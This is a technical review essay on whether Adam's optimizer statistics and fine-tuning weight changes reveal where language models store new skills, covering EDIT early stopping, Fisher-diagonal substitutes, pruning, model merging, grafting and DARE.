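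Two of the published results suggest that the cosines moved a lot in practice. In 100 GSM8K examples, D averaged 0.089, which corresponds to shifts of about 0.4, although a few steps with very few visible tokens could account for most of that average. Also, a block with Ω = 6 would end at its seventh step if D never exceeded the threshold, but at 128 tokens, blocks ended after about 20 of their 32 steps. D must therefore have exceeded the threshold well into many blocks, unless the code differs from the published formulas.

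Hsieh and colleagues chose the thresholds δ and Ω separately for each benchmark and length, from six values of δ and four of Ω, using 20% of the training data as a validation set. The first block always had δ = 0.05 and Ω = 6. For later blocks, the chosen δ ranged from 0.025 to 0.55.

Countdown at 256 tokens had the largest gain in accuracy and the largest saving, and it used the loosest setting, δ = 0.55 with Ω = 12. Exceeding 0.55 would require the cosines to shift by about 1.1, for instance with half the tokens going from −0.55 to 0.55 and the other half doing the reverse. If such shifts are rare, the rule does little more than end each later block at step 13, and u may contribute very little to the headline result.

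Hsieh and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy per step, which can favour a faster but less accurate model. On the GSM8K test at 512 tokens, the full run reaches 81.2% accuracy in 256 steps, or 0.317 points per step. EDIT reaches 76.2% in an average of 225.8 steps, or 0.337 points per step, so it scores higher on this measure even though its accuracy is 5 percentage points lower.

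They also derive a guarantee that stopping early won't change the outcome, and report that 72.3% of early stops satisfy it. One of its conditions is that Ω√(δ/2) must be less than half the gap between the two largest shares. The gap can't exceed 1, so Ω√(δ/2) must be below 0.5, but the smallest values they considered, δ = 0.025 and Ω = 6, give 0.67. The 72.3% could make sense if they replaced δ with the divergences they observed, which may have been far smaller, but they state the condition in terms of δ.

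Even with a valid guarantee of this kind, the model could still change the words of its answer. The shares are spread over token positions, so the "top token" that the guarantee protects is the position whose activation aligns best with u.

### Could the released adapter supply the same map?

Hsieh and colleagues argue that developers throw away valuable information when they discard optimizer records. For LoRA's B matrix, much of it may survive in the finished weights. B starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of all its steps. If the learning rate η is constant, there is no weight decay, and U is exactly the update Adam applied, then after K steps

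B = −η(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_K) = −ηKŪ

The averaged U (Ū) is therefore the final B matrix up to scale. The length of each row of Ū is the length of the same row of B divided by ηK, and dividing every length by the same constant doesn't change the cosine. Under these conditions, EDIT would make the same decisions if one computed u from the finished adapter (the trained A and B matrices), without any training records.

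Actual runs depart from these conditions. Hsieh and colleagues don't give their learning-rate schedule or weight decay, but Zhao and colleagues' settings for the same model, dataset and LoRA rank indicate how much the departures might matter. Zhao and colleagues used 2,460 steps, a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.00001 to zero, and a weight decay of 0.1.

Weight decay hardly matters at these settings, because it would remove only about 0.1% of a weight's value over the whole run. Leaving bias correction out of EDIT's U also has a minor effect. With this recipe's β₂ of 0.99, the omission doubles U at the tenth step, but the excess is under 3% by the 300th.

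The falling learning rate has a larger effect. The first half of the run accounts for 75% of the movement in B but only 50% of the average of U. The two still agree if U was steady throughout. Even for an entry that received only noise, the average and the sign-reversed final value would have a correlation of about 0.87.

One could easily check whether ranking the rows of the final B by length gives nearly the same order as u, and whether EDIT works as well with those lengths in place of u. If so, outsiders could build the map for any model whose developer releases the adapter separately instead of adding BA to the main weights. The row lengths would still depend on how training divided the adapter between B and A, since different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

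### A useful stopping rule or a correct map?

EDIT could save computation even if its map were wrong. As a block nears completion, the surrounding text changes less and the activations of the visible tokens tend to stabilize, so their cosines with almost any fixed vector would stabilize too. The results would support the map only if u worked better than vectors that carry no information about reasoning.

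Hsieh and colleagues report no test that replaces u with a random or shuffled version, or with a vector of all ones, which may be the most revealing substitute. If every entry of Ū were pure noise, each row would combine 128 noisy numbers, and the row lengths would differ by only about 6%. The cosine between u and a vector of ones would then be about 0.998, so the two would give almost identical stopping times. The real u may be much more uneven, but the published results don't include its spread.

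Hsieh and colleagues plot the updates to B at training step 105 as a landscape with pronounced peaks, which they take to mark weights critical for reasoning. But as the previous section explained, one step's updates are probably mostly noise, and among the 524,288 entries of B, noise alone would produce some peaks more than four times the typical size. They contrast this plot with the one for A, whose updates they describe as minimal, yet they also describe pronounced peaks in the caption for A. Each entry is rescaled to lie between 0 and 255, so the plots can't show whether B's updates were larger than A's.

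Their comparison of modules likewise leaves the map untested. They measured the average D on 100 GSM8K validation examples and preferred the lowest value.

| Source of the signal | Average D, using row lengths | Average D, using row means |
|---|---|---|
| Query, B matrix | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Value, B matrix | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| Key, B matrix | 0.124 | 0.139 |
| Query, A matrix | 0.142 | 0.168 |

The B matrix of the query module gave the most stable signal, with a score of 0.089 compared with 0.142 for the A matrix, where lower is more stable. But a signal that never changed would score a perfect zero and be useless for deciding when to stop. Accuracy with each module would have been more informative.

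The paper also compares the typical size of gradients during generation with that of gradients during fine-tuning. Generation has no correct answer to compute a loss from, so Hsieh and colleagues use the KL divergence between the model's predictions at successive steps and compute its gradient with respect to B. In one example from each benchmark, the two sizes were closest between steps 18 and 23, near where EDIT tends to stop. But they define convergence as the step where the sizes are closest, and every run has such a step. The calculation also doesn't involve u, so at most it supports stopping at about that time.

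The accuracy results compare EDIT only with full-length runs, so they can't show that it is better than simpler ways of stopping early, the most basic of which is a shorter run. At 128 tokens, EDIT's average ranged from 38.1 to 42.8 steps across the five benchmarks, so a fixed limit of 40 would have saved about as much. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested shorter runs in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*. On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B scored 77.1% with all its steps, 76.2% with half of them, and 76.8% with their adaptive rule, Prophet.

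Adaptive rules have an advantage in principle. *Commit Locally, Exit Globally* (2026) examines when LLaDA-8B's answers stop changing in full runs on three benchmarks, and argues that no fixed stopping point suits both answers that settle early and those that settle late. Several methods adapt to this difference using only the model's predictions. Prophet fills in all the remaining positions once the leading candidate for each answer token is far enough ahead of the runner-up. KLASS is the closest to EDIT because it also checks for a small KL divergence between successive steps, but it measures the divergence on the predicted words. Comparing KLASS with EDIT would therefore help show what the map contributes.

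Such a comparison has to test all the rules in the same set-up. *Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026) compared several this way and found that Prophet cut LLaDA-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.5% to 64.4%, whereas Li and colleagues had measured a loss of only 0.3 points. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, KLASS, which has no access to training records, ran 2.45 times as fast as full decoding and raised GSM8K accuracy from 81.1% to 82.7%.

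The map is correct only if the weights it marks matter in one of the senses set out at the beginning. Hsieh and colleagues did not reset or remove the marked weights to see whether reasoning suffered, a basic check for any signature. Their results therefore support using EDIT to save steps on some tasks, most clearly Countdown, but do not show that the rows with the largest averaged updates are where the model learned to reason.

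Besides EDIT's need for training records, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds have to suit each task and that they tested it only with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the finished weights alone wouldn't be enough to recover anything like averaged U, because pretrained weights don't start at zero. One would also need the original model to calculate how much the weights changed.

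## Do Adam's averages of squared gradients measure importance better than update size?

Averaged updates, which EDIT relies on, leave out how large a weight's gradients were. Adam records that size in the second moment, v. Several groups have used v as a low-compute substitute for the Fisher diagonal, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. The substitute works fairly well, but sensitivity alone is a poor guide to which weights matter, and v is useful mainly when multiplied by a distance, such as the weight's size or how far fine-tuning moved it.

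### What the Fisher diagonal estimates

Suppose we move one weight θ by a small amount δ and measure the change in the model's predictions by their KL divergence, D. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so it starts flat and then grows with the square of δ. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive the rule

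D ≈ ½Fδ²

F = average of (d log p(y) / dθ)²

Here p(y) is the model's probability for an output y. F is an average over inputs from the data and outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, and F is the diagonal entry that pairs θ with itself.

If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data, the expected loss rises by the same ½Fδ². The increase is therefore proportional to F and to the square of the distance the weight moves. Setting the weight to zero moves it by its whole value w, which raises the loss by an estimated ½Fw². Resetting it to its value before fine-tuning moves it by the weight change Δ, which raises the loss by an estimated ½FΔ².

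The two-weight model from the first section, which computes (a + b)x with a = 2.5 and b = 0.5 after fine-tuning, shows why the distance matters. If we treat its squared error as a negative log-likelihood, F is the average of x² for both weights, so F alone can't distinguish them. Multiplying F by w² correctly predicts that removing a increases the error 25 times as much as removing b, and multiplying F by Δ² correctly predicts that resetting either weight increases the error by the same amount.

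The estimate is exact here because the loss is quadratic and we change one weight at a time. Setting both weights to zero would raise the loss by 4.5x², but adding the increases from zeroing each weight separately gives only 3.25x². Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave the loss unchanged, although the diagonal estimate is an increase of x². In a real network, pruning changes millions of weights together, often by large amounts, so ½Fw² can be far off.

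### How v differs from the Fisher diagonal

Adam's v is also an average of squared gradients, but Adam averages the gradients within a batch before squaring them. Suppose a weight's gradient on single examples has mean μ and variance σ². For a batch of B examples,

average of the squares = μ² + σ²

average square of the batch mean = μ² + σ²/B

If μ is zero, v and the average squared gradient of single examples differ only by the factor B, which doesn't affect a ranking. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* proves this case, assuming that training has converged, but fine-tuning often stops earlier. With batches of 128 examples, a weight with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1 has a v more than twice that of a weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1, although their average squared single-example gradients differ by only 1%. So v, like U, increases partly with how consistent the gradient's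 direction is.

The second moment also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had other values. At β₂ = 0.999, the latest 1,000 steps make up 63% of the average. *Fishers for Free?*, which tested v as a substitute, says v averages over about 10,000 steps, but 1/(1 − 0.999) is 1,000. Many fine-tuning runs are shorter than 1,000 steps. One of the models in the merging study trained on 29,980 examples in batches of 128, or about 234 steps. If β₂ was 0.999, the first step's squared gradient counted 79% as much as the last step's in the final v.

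The remaining difference is that F uses outputs drawn from the model's predictions, whereas training uses the correct answers from the data. Researchers call the version with correct answers the empirical Fisher. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and a weight directly raises the score of one of them. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.99, F is 0.0099. The squared gradient is 0.0001 if the word is correct and 0.98 if it is wrong. These average to 0.0099 if the model is right 99% of the time, so the empirical Fisher agrees with F only when the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

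Li and colleagues cite Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019), who argue against using the empirical Fisher in optimization, but note that it remains popular for measuring importance because it takes less computation. Berman and colleagues avoid it because it can be a poor measure of curvature (how sharply the loss bends) when the model doesn't fit the data perfectly. It can also fail when the fit is perfect. In the two-weight model, all gradients vanish once the output is exactly 3x, so the empirical Fisher is zero for both weights, even though removing a would ruin the model. This is a serious problem for mapping what a model relies on, because the weights behind a skill it has fully learned may have very small gradients.

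### Can v replace the Fisher diagonal?

Li and colleagues replaced the Fisher diagonal with v in six existing methods. They computed the Fisher diagonal with correct answers, so their comparison doesn't test the difference between the empirical Fisher and F. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for choosing a useful earlier task, where a score of 1 means the method always ranked the best task first.

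| Use | Model | Fisher diagonal | v | Alternative using neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by weighted averaging | Eight T5-Large models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
| Merging by matching gradients | RoBERTa models | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 (plain averaging) |
| Pruning 75% of the weights | VGG-13, an image network | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random pruning) |
| Choosing which weights keep their fine-tuned values | BERT-Large | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
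| Choosing a useful earlier task to train on | BERT, classification tasks | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 (largest dataset first) |
| Protecting earlier tasks during new training | Small image network | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 (no protection) |

The results for v are close to those for the Fisher diagonal in most rows, and the larger differences favor v in some rows and the Fisher diagonal in others. In the merging row with the largest difference, accuracy was unstable. On one of the eight datasets, plain averaging scored 45.1%, v 36.1% and the Fisher diagonal 12.6%. The second merging method is a weak test of either measure, since plain averaging did almost as well.

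These experiments support v as a replacement for the Fisher diagonal, but they don't show that either is better than a simpler score. The pruning score was w²F or w²v, so weight size alone might explain why both did better than random pruning. The BERT-Large test most directly addresses which changes matter, because it resets the unselected weights to their old values. But it uses a random baseline, which doesn't show whether ranking by |Δ| would have done as well. The paper also gives the share of weights kept as 50% in one place and 0.50% in another, and the smaller share would make this a much harder test.

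The last row shows where the scale of v matters. The network learned ten groups of images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, one after another. During each new group, a penalty of ½λF(θ − θ_old)² discouraged changes to weights that earlier groups needed. Using v as F without rescaling gave 61.5% accuracy, no better than no penalty. Multiplying v by the number of examples used in the original Fisher calculation raised accuracy to 75.3%. Li and colleagues describe this factor as a useful heuristic without a formal justification.

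Multiplying all of a model's v values by the same factor doesn't change how its weights rank. It also doesn't change the result of a merge if the factor is the same for every model. But the factor would matter in a merge of models trained with different batch sizes. Raising the batch size from 32 examples to 256 divides the noise part of v by 8, so the model trained with larger batches would have less influence on the merge for a reason unrelated to its skill.

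Training length may matter too. When Li and colleagues merged the checkpoints with the best individual accuracy instead of the final ones, the result with v fell from 58.0% to 55.1%, while the result with the Fisher diagonal rose from 53.6% to 59.0%. They suggest that v in the earlier checkpoints was based on too few steps. In the pruning test, however, shortening training from 15 epochs (passes through the data) to 10 changed the result with v from 63.9% to 64.3%, within the variation between runs. The drop in the merging test may therefore be due more to the instability of merging than to a general weakness of v.

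### Does sensitivity add anything to weight size?

Berman and colleagues compared the Fisher diagonal with weight size. They trained a fully connected network and a transformer on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, then removed weights from lowest to highest score by each measure, without retraining. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over pruning levels from 0% to 100% of the weights. To compute the Fisher diagonal, they sampled outputs from the model's predictions, so these results avoid the problems of the empirical Fisher.

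| Network and images | Weight size, \|w\| | F alone | \|w\|√F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.865 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.791 |

F alone was worse than weight size in three tests and equal to it in the fourth. Pruning half of the CIFAR-10 transformer by F alone preserved 29% of its original accuracy, compared with over 94% for the combined score. A weight near zero can have a very high F, but removing it hardly changes the model. Ranking by F keeps such weights and removes large ones with moderate sensitivity.

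The combined score ranks weights in the same order as ½Fw², the estimated increase in loss from removing a weight. For the results in the table, Berman and colleagues recomputed F after each round of pruning. When F was computed only once, the combined score was slightly worse than weight size in the first test, 0.891 against 0.907. A v saved at the end of training is also a single measurement, so it becomes less accurate as pruning changes the model. All four networks were small, with at most about 546,000 weights.

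In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested v itself on a language model, OPT-125M. They continued training it on general text while gradually setting more weights to zero, chosen by scores from Adam's current state. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. For each score, it gives the better result from comparing weights across the whole model or within each layer.

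| Score | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size, \|w\| | 32.4 | 47.6 |
| First moment times weight, \|mw\| | 36.5 | 54.3 |
| w²v | 30.8 | 43.8 |
| w²F, with the empirical Fisher recomputed on 512 samples | 31.0 | 43.8 |

Reusing v, Adam's average of squared gradients, worked as well as recomputing the empirical Fisher and better than using weight size alone. The score based on m, Adam's average of the gradients themselves, did worse than weight size in most comparisons, perhaps partly because m reflects only about the last ten batches and is therefore noisy.

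The advantage of v was less consistent on a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B. When Jang and colleagues removed 90% of its weights in a single step and then retrained it, w²v gave a slightly worse perplexity than weight size (14.1 against 13.2). With 99% removed, w²v gave a much better perplexity (28.4 against 50.4). Their best results on this model combined w²v with gradual pruning, so those results don't show how much the score helped on its own.

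A score computed on general text may also miss weights that a particular skill needs. When Jang and colleagues used their full method to remove 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base, its perplexity rose from 6.9 to 9.0, but its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 87.6% to 28.1%. Other pruning methods might cause similar damage, but the result shows that low perplexity on general text is not enough to confirm that a score identifies the weights needed for mathematics.

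### Multiplying v by the weight change

To find which changes matter for a new skill, we need each weight's change during fine-tuning, Δ, instead of its distance from zero, w. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics* proposes OTA merging, which scores each weight by Δ²v, where v is Adam's average of the weight's squared gradients. Up to a constant, this is the estimated increase in loss from undoing the weight's change, ½FΔ², with v in place of the Fisher information F.

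The score also reverses Adam's division by √v. If v and the learning rate η stay roughly constant over a run of K steps, and weight decay is negligible, then

Δ ≈ −η(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K)/√v

|Δ|√v ≈ η|m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K|

The sum of the first moments is close to the sum of the gradients, so ranking by Δ²v gives roughly the same order as ranking by how far plain SGD would have moved each weight given the same gradients. When v is stable, the score corrects both of the misleading rankings described in the section on update size. The weight with the tiny steady gradient has a |Δ|√v about a million times smaller than the weight with a steady gradient of 1, and noise no longer lowers a weight's score.

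In the merging study, researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B into five specialists, for mathematics, coding, general instructions, knowledge recall and precise instructions. In three of them, they kept only the changes that ranked highest by either Δ²v or |Δ| (grafting) and compared the results. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Δ²v scored 0.10 to 0.16 higher than |Δ| at densities of 1% to 5%, a substantial difference given that the unmodified specialist scored 0.717. The gap was smaller at higher densities.

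At a density of 20%, the coding specialist scored 0.834 on the HumanEval benchmark, above its original 0.788. The researchers suggest that removing low-scoring changes gets rid of noise. That may be right, but the gain is fewer than eight of the benchmark's 164 problems, so chance could explain it.

The researchers also merged all five specialists. OTA first applies a Δ²v mask to each specialist, then averages the remaining changes, weighting each in proportion to √v. The closest competitor, TIES, drops small changes according to |Δ| and resolves conflicts in direction among the rest.

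| Merging method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.551 |
| Averaging weighted by the Fisher diagonal | 0.541 |
| Averaging weighted by √v | 0.536 |
| Δ²v masks, then plain averaging | 0.560 |
| TIES | 0.565 |
| Δ²v masks, then averaging weighted by √v (OTA) | 0.582 |

OTA did best, but this doesn't show that Δ²v selects better changes than |Δ| for merging. Δ²v masks with plain averaging scored slightly below TIES. Weighting by √v improved the merge with masks but made it worse without them, so OTA's advantage depends on using both. It also depends on tuning the density separately for each specialist. With one density for all five, neither OTA nor TIES did better than plain averaging.

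The score that Moayedikia and Troncoso accumulate during training is similar. Their optimizer, UMTAM, keeps running averages of squared gradients for each row and column of a weight matrix, R and C, and updates the score of the weight in row i and column j by

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)(θₜ − θ₀)²√(RᵢCⱼ)

The score averages the squared distance from the starting value θ₀ over time, weighted by an estimate of sensitivity. A weight that moves away and later returns keeps some of its score, even if its final Δ is zero. This may help describe the training run, but it is a disadvantage when trying to identify which changes the finished model contains.

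Moayedikia and Troncoso report that their score selected weights better than size alone at every sparsity level they tested and improved merging by 1.6% over strong baselines on language-understanding tasks. Their method, UMTAM, computes updates differently from Adam, so these results support the general approach but don't directly test Adam's averages of squared gradients.

### Different masks can preserve the same skill

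In the merging study, masks based on |Δ| and on Δ²v both preserved the specialists' performance at a density of 40%, but they favoured nearly opposite parts of the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Ranking by |Δ| kept more changes in the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to each other. Ranking by Δ²v kept more in the value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between them.

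For the mathematics specialist, the difference was extreme in some layers.

| Matrix | Share of changes kept by \|Δ\| | Share kept by Δ²v |
|---|---|---|
| Query, first layer | about 30% | 1% |
| Value, fifth layer | 42% | 82% |

The Δ²v mask therefore left out at least 29 of every 30 changes that the |Δ| mask kept in the first query matrix, yet it still preserved the skill. In the fifth value matrix, at least 40% of all changes were in the Δ²v mask but not in the |Δ| mask, which also preserved the skill. So each mask is a sufficient set of changes, not the only location of mathematical ability, and a model with many redundant changes can have many such sets.

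Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast when pruning whole weights instead of changes. When they ranked all of OPT-125M's weights by size, they removed almost everything from the value and output matrices of some layers but left the query and key matrices relatively dense. Including v in the score spread the pruning more evenly. In both studies, ranking by distance alone favoured query and key matrices, and including sensitivity shifted the selection towards value and output matrices. Researchers who report only one ranking could easily mistake this effect of the score for a property of the model.

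### Why v looks similar across tasks

The five specialists had very similar second moments, even though their tasks were very different. In the value matrix of one middle layer, the largest and smallest sensitivities within a specialist differed by a factor of about 10,000. But for almost every weight, the sensitivities differed by a factor of less than 5 across specialists. Ranking weights by v alone would therefore select many of the same ones for mathematics and coding.

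The second moments still differ somewhat between tasks. As a control, the researchers trained two coding models on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. The second moments of these two models were almost identical, while those of the coding and mathematics specialists differed far more. This suggests that second moments contain some information about the task, on top of a much larger pattern that all the specialists share.

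In the shared pattern, each entry in a matrix of second moments was close to the product of one number for its row and one for its column. These products accounted for at least 77% of the sum of each matrix's squared entries. A likely reason is that a weight's gradient on one token is its input multiplied by the error signal at its output. If inputs and error signals vary fairly independently, the average squared gradient is close to the average squared input times the average squared error signal. In that case, v mainly reflects which inputs are active and which outputs are sensitive, and the specialists probably inherited many of these from the base model.

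Replacing each specialist's full v with this product reduced its size from 29.9 GB to 12.6 MB and lowered the average merging score only from 0.582 to 0.571. Most of v's benefit therefore didn't require a separate value for every weight.

This also affects how to interpret the Δ²v masks. In four query matrices from early and late layers of the mathematics specialist, these masks dropped every change in more than 85% of the rows. Masks based on |Δ| did not have this pattern. The researchers take such structure as evidence of where fine-tuning stores a task, but part of it may come from the base model, because Δ²v masks tend to drop rows with low values of v whatever the task is.

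The researchers also report that the masks for mathematics, coding and precise instructions all dropped the same 97.8% of the changes in the first layer's query and key matrices. But if each mask drops 99% of the changes, any three masks must have at least 97% in common. The researchers' finding that the masks kept changes from nearly the same few inputs is better evidence of a shared pattern.

It may be possible to recover the task-specific part of v by comparing models. To choose an earlier task, Li and colleagues averaged v over groups of weights and, for each pair of tasks, divided each task's averages by the sum for both. This reduces the influence of whatever the tasks have in common, and the resulting scores predicted useful earlier tasks better than dataset size did. But because of the averaging, this is evidence about groups of weights, such as matrices, not individual weights.

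For individual weights, one could combine the mathematics specialist's Δ with the coding specialist's v. If the resulting mask preserved mathematical ability as well as the original mask did, almost all the task-specific information in Δ²v would come from Δ. The merging study doesn't report this test, but its five specialists and their saved second moments would be enough to run it.

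## Do the weights that moved most carry the new behaviour?

To find out which weight changes carry a new behaviour, researchers have to alter the model and see whether the behaviour survives. Their experiments show that a tiny share of the changes can be enough for a task, but that picking the largest changes is usually not the best way to find them. Many different selections can work for the same task.

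A set of weight changes is sufficient for a behaviour if the model still shows that behaviour when every other weight has its value from before fine-tuning. The set is necessary if undoing only those changes removes the behaviour. It is specific if keeping or undoing the changes affects this behaviour much more than others.

A set of weight changes can be sufficient for the new behaviour without being necessary. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever some internal score is above 1, and fine-tuning made two changes that each add 2 to the score. Either change is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. In the two-weight model from the first section, by contrast, resetting either weight undoes half of the improvement, so both changes are necessary for the full result and neither is sufficient on its own.

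### Keeping a few changes and resetting the rest

Grafting tests whether a set of weight changes is enough to produce the new behaviour. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues used it in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) on RoBERTa-base, which they fine-tuned on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

The search for each mask started from the 0.001% of weights that had moved most. It gave every weight an adjustable number between 0 (old value) and 1 (fine-tuned value), then took 100 gradient steps on these numbers to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The resulting masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. The table shows average results for the larger of two training set sizes. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy.

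| Tasks | Score, fine-tuned | Score, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two sentences | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

In this setting, the grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. That share slightly overstates how well they did, because guessing already earns part of the score. On QNLI, where guessing between the two possible answers gets about 50%, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 88.0% and the graft's was 84.7%. The graft therefore kept 96% of the score but only 91% of the margin above guessing.

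The graft recovers most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, with a lower calibration error. The other 99.99% of changes therefore add little accuracy, but they seem to cause much of the fine-tuned model's overconfidence.

At low densities, masks made of the weights that moved most did much worse than optimized masks. But the optimization started from those weights and kept many of them, so how far a weight moved is a useful first guess at whether it carries the new behaviour.

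The result is hard to interpret because the search uses the task's correct answers, which makes it a form of training. The choice of 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits of information about the task, so the search could find a combination that works but that the fine-tuned model doesn't rely on. Running the same search on weight changes with shuffled positions would show how well it can do when there is no real skill to find.

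These grafts also came from models trained with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on a single task, they found no sparse graft that worked well unless they added a penalty on the total size of the changes. This is probably because Adam rescales gradients, which spreads the changes over many more weights. The 0.01% figure may therefore not hold for ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW.

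To test specificity, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a separate mask for each task. Each graft improved its own task and a few related ones. For example, the graft for one sentiment task also improved another sentiment task, and vice versa. Combining the masks for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks, without similar gains on unrelated ones. In this setting, task-specific grafts also appeared with AdamW and no penalty.

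### Dropping changes at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed DARE (drop and rescale), which selects weights at random, without an importance score. It resets the selected weights to their values before fine-tuning and enlarges the remaining changes to compensate. If 10% of the changes are kept, each is multiplied by ten.

The tests covered models with up to 70 billion weights, fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or following instructions. Dropping 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights had little effect on performance. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model, still did well after losing 99% of its changes, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed when they lost that many.

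DARE works because rescaling keeps the total effect the same on average. Suppose 10,000 changes each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 10. Keeping a random 10% of them and multiplying those by ten gives a total of about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the same total came from 100 changes of 0.1 each, the standard deviation would be 3, and the result would be unreliable. So when DARE succeeds, the skill probably depends on many small changes.

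At a density of 10%, DARE resets about nine in ten of the largest changes along with nine in ten of the rest, and the skill survives. This undercuts the claim that particular large changes are necessary. The largest changes may still be necessary as a group, because about a tenth of them remain, each scaled up tenfold, which keeps their combined effect roughly the same. Testing this would require resetting only the largest changes, say the top 1%, and keeping the rest.

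Yu and colleagues also compared DARE with keeping the largest changes. DARE did better in most cases, especially at low densities. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Yu and colleagues had rescaled only DARE's random selections. Rescaling the largest changes too made the results worse. At a density of 30%, it lowered the GSM8K score of a model with 7 billion weights from 46.7% to 0.4%.

The rescaling factor explains at least part of this. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% account for about 58% of the total absolute change. Multiplying them by DARE's factor of 3.3 would bring the total to nearly twice the original, while a factor of 1.7 would restore it. A fairer test would tune the factor for each kind of mask.

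DARE fails when the changes are too large. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping 10% of the differences from Llama 2 reduced WizardCoder's HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE works when changes stay within about 0.002.

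Size isn't the whole explanation, because it also matters whether the changes reinforce each other. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, derived a rule for the damage from DARE at density p:

relative damage ≈ (1 − p) / (pρ)

Damage here is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after dropping weight changes, relative to the divergence that fine-tuning caused. ρ compares the effect of the actual changes with that of changes of the same sizes but random signs. In the example with 10,000 equal contributions, ρ is 10,000. At a density of 10%, the rule gives 0.0009, the square of the 3% error in the total.

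Shiromani tested the rule on six released models. For the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo-2-1B, which had a ρ of 474, keeping 1% of the changes caused 22% damage, close to the predicted 21%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had a ρ of 18, keeping 10% caused 53% damage. The rule was accurate to within about a factor of two when the predicted damage was below 50%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, often had a ρ of 6 or less in Shiromani's measurements. For those values, the rule predicts damage of at least 150% at a density of 10%. This prediction seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, but they measured benchmark scores on other models, and a model's word probabilities can shift considerably before its answers become wrong.

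### Training only the selected weights

A mask can also determine which weights may change during training. If the model learns the task, the selected weights were enough to learn it with the others frozen. But ordinary fine-tuning may store the skill elsewhere. Panigrahi and colleagues found that training only a model's biases (constants added to the outputs of its layers) gave 92.4% accuracy on a sentiment task, versus 92.3% for full fine-tuning. Yet grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model worked poorly.

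In *MoFO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Adam's first moment, m, to choose which weights to train. At every step, their optimizer updates only the weights with the largest |m| in each weight matrix or other block. This is meant to keep the model close to its original state while it learns a new task, so that it forgets less. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 39,500 mathematics examples and compared several selection rules, each updating 10% of the weights per step.

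| Weights updated at each step | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.7 | 43.9 |
| All | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Largest first moment, \|m\| | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| Largest normalized update, \|U\| | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| Largest current gradient | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Random | 35.0 | 44.0 |

Chen and colleagues tried a random mask of equal size, and the model learned much less mathematics with it. The first moment also did better than U, as one might expect since U leaves out the gradient's size. But that gap is only 3.2 points on a test of 1,319 questions. Its standard error is about 1.9 points if we treat the scores as independent, so chance could explain the gap.

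The random baseline is also at a disadvantage because it draws a new mask at every step, so each weight moves in only about one step out of ten. With the same learning rate and number of steps, this is similar to training the whole model at a tenth of the learning rate. In the main comparison, another method chose half of the blocks at random at each step and scored 47.5 on GSM8K, almost the same as MoFO's 47.7. Its general ability score was also similar, at 43.8 compared with 44.3.

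MoFO's mask also changes during the run, so its success doesn't identify a fixed set of weights. That success supports using m to choose which weights to update next, but it doesn't show that the finished model stores mathematics in the weights with the largest m.

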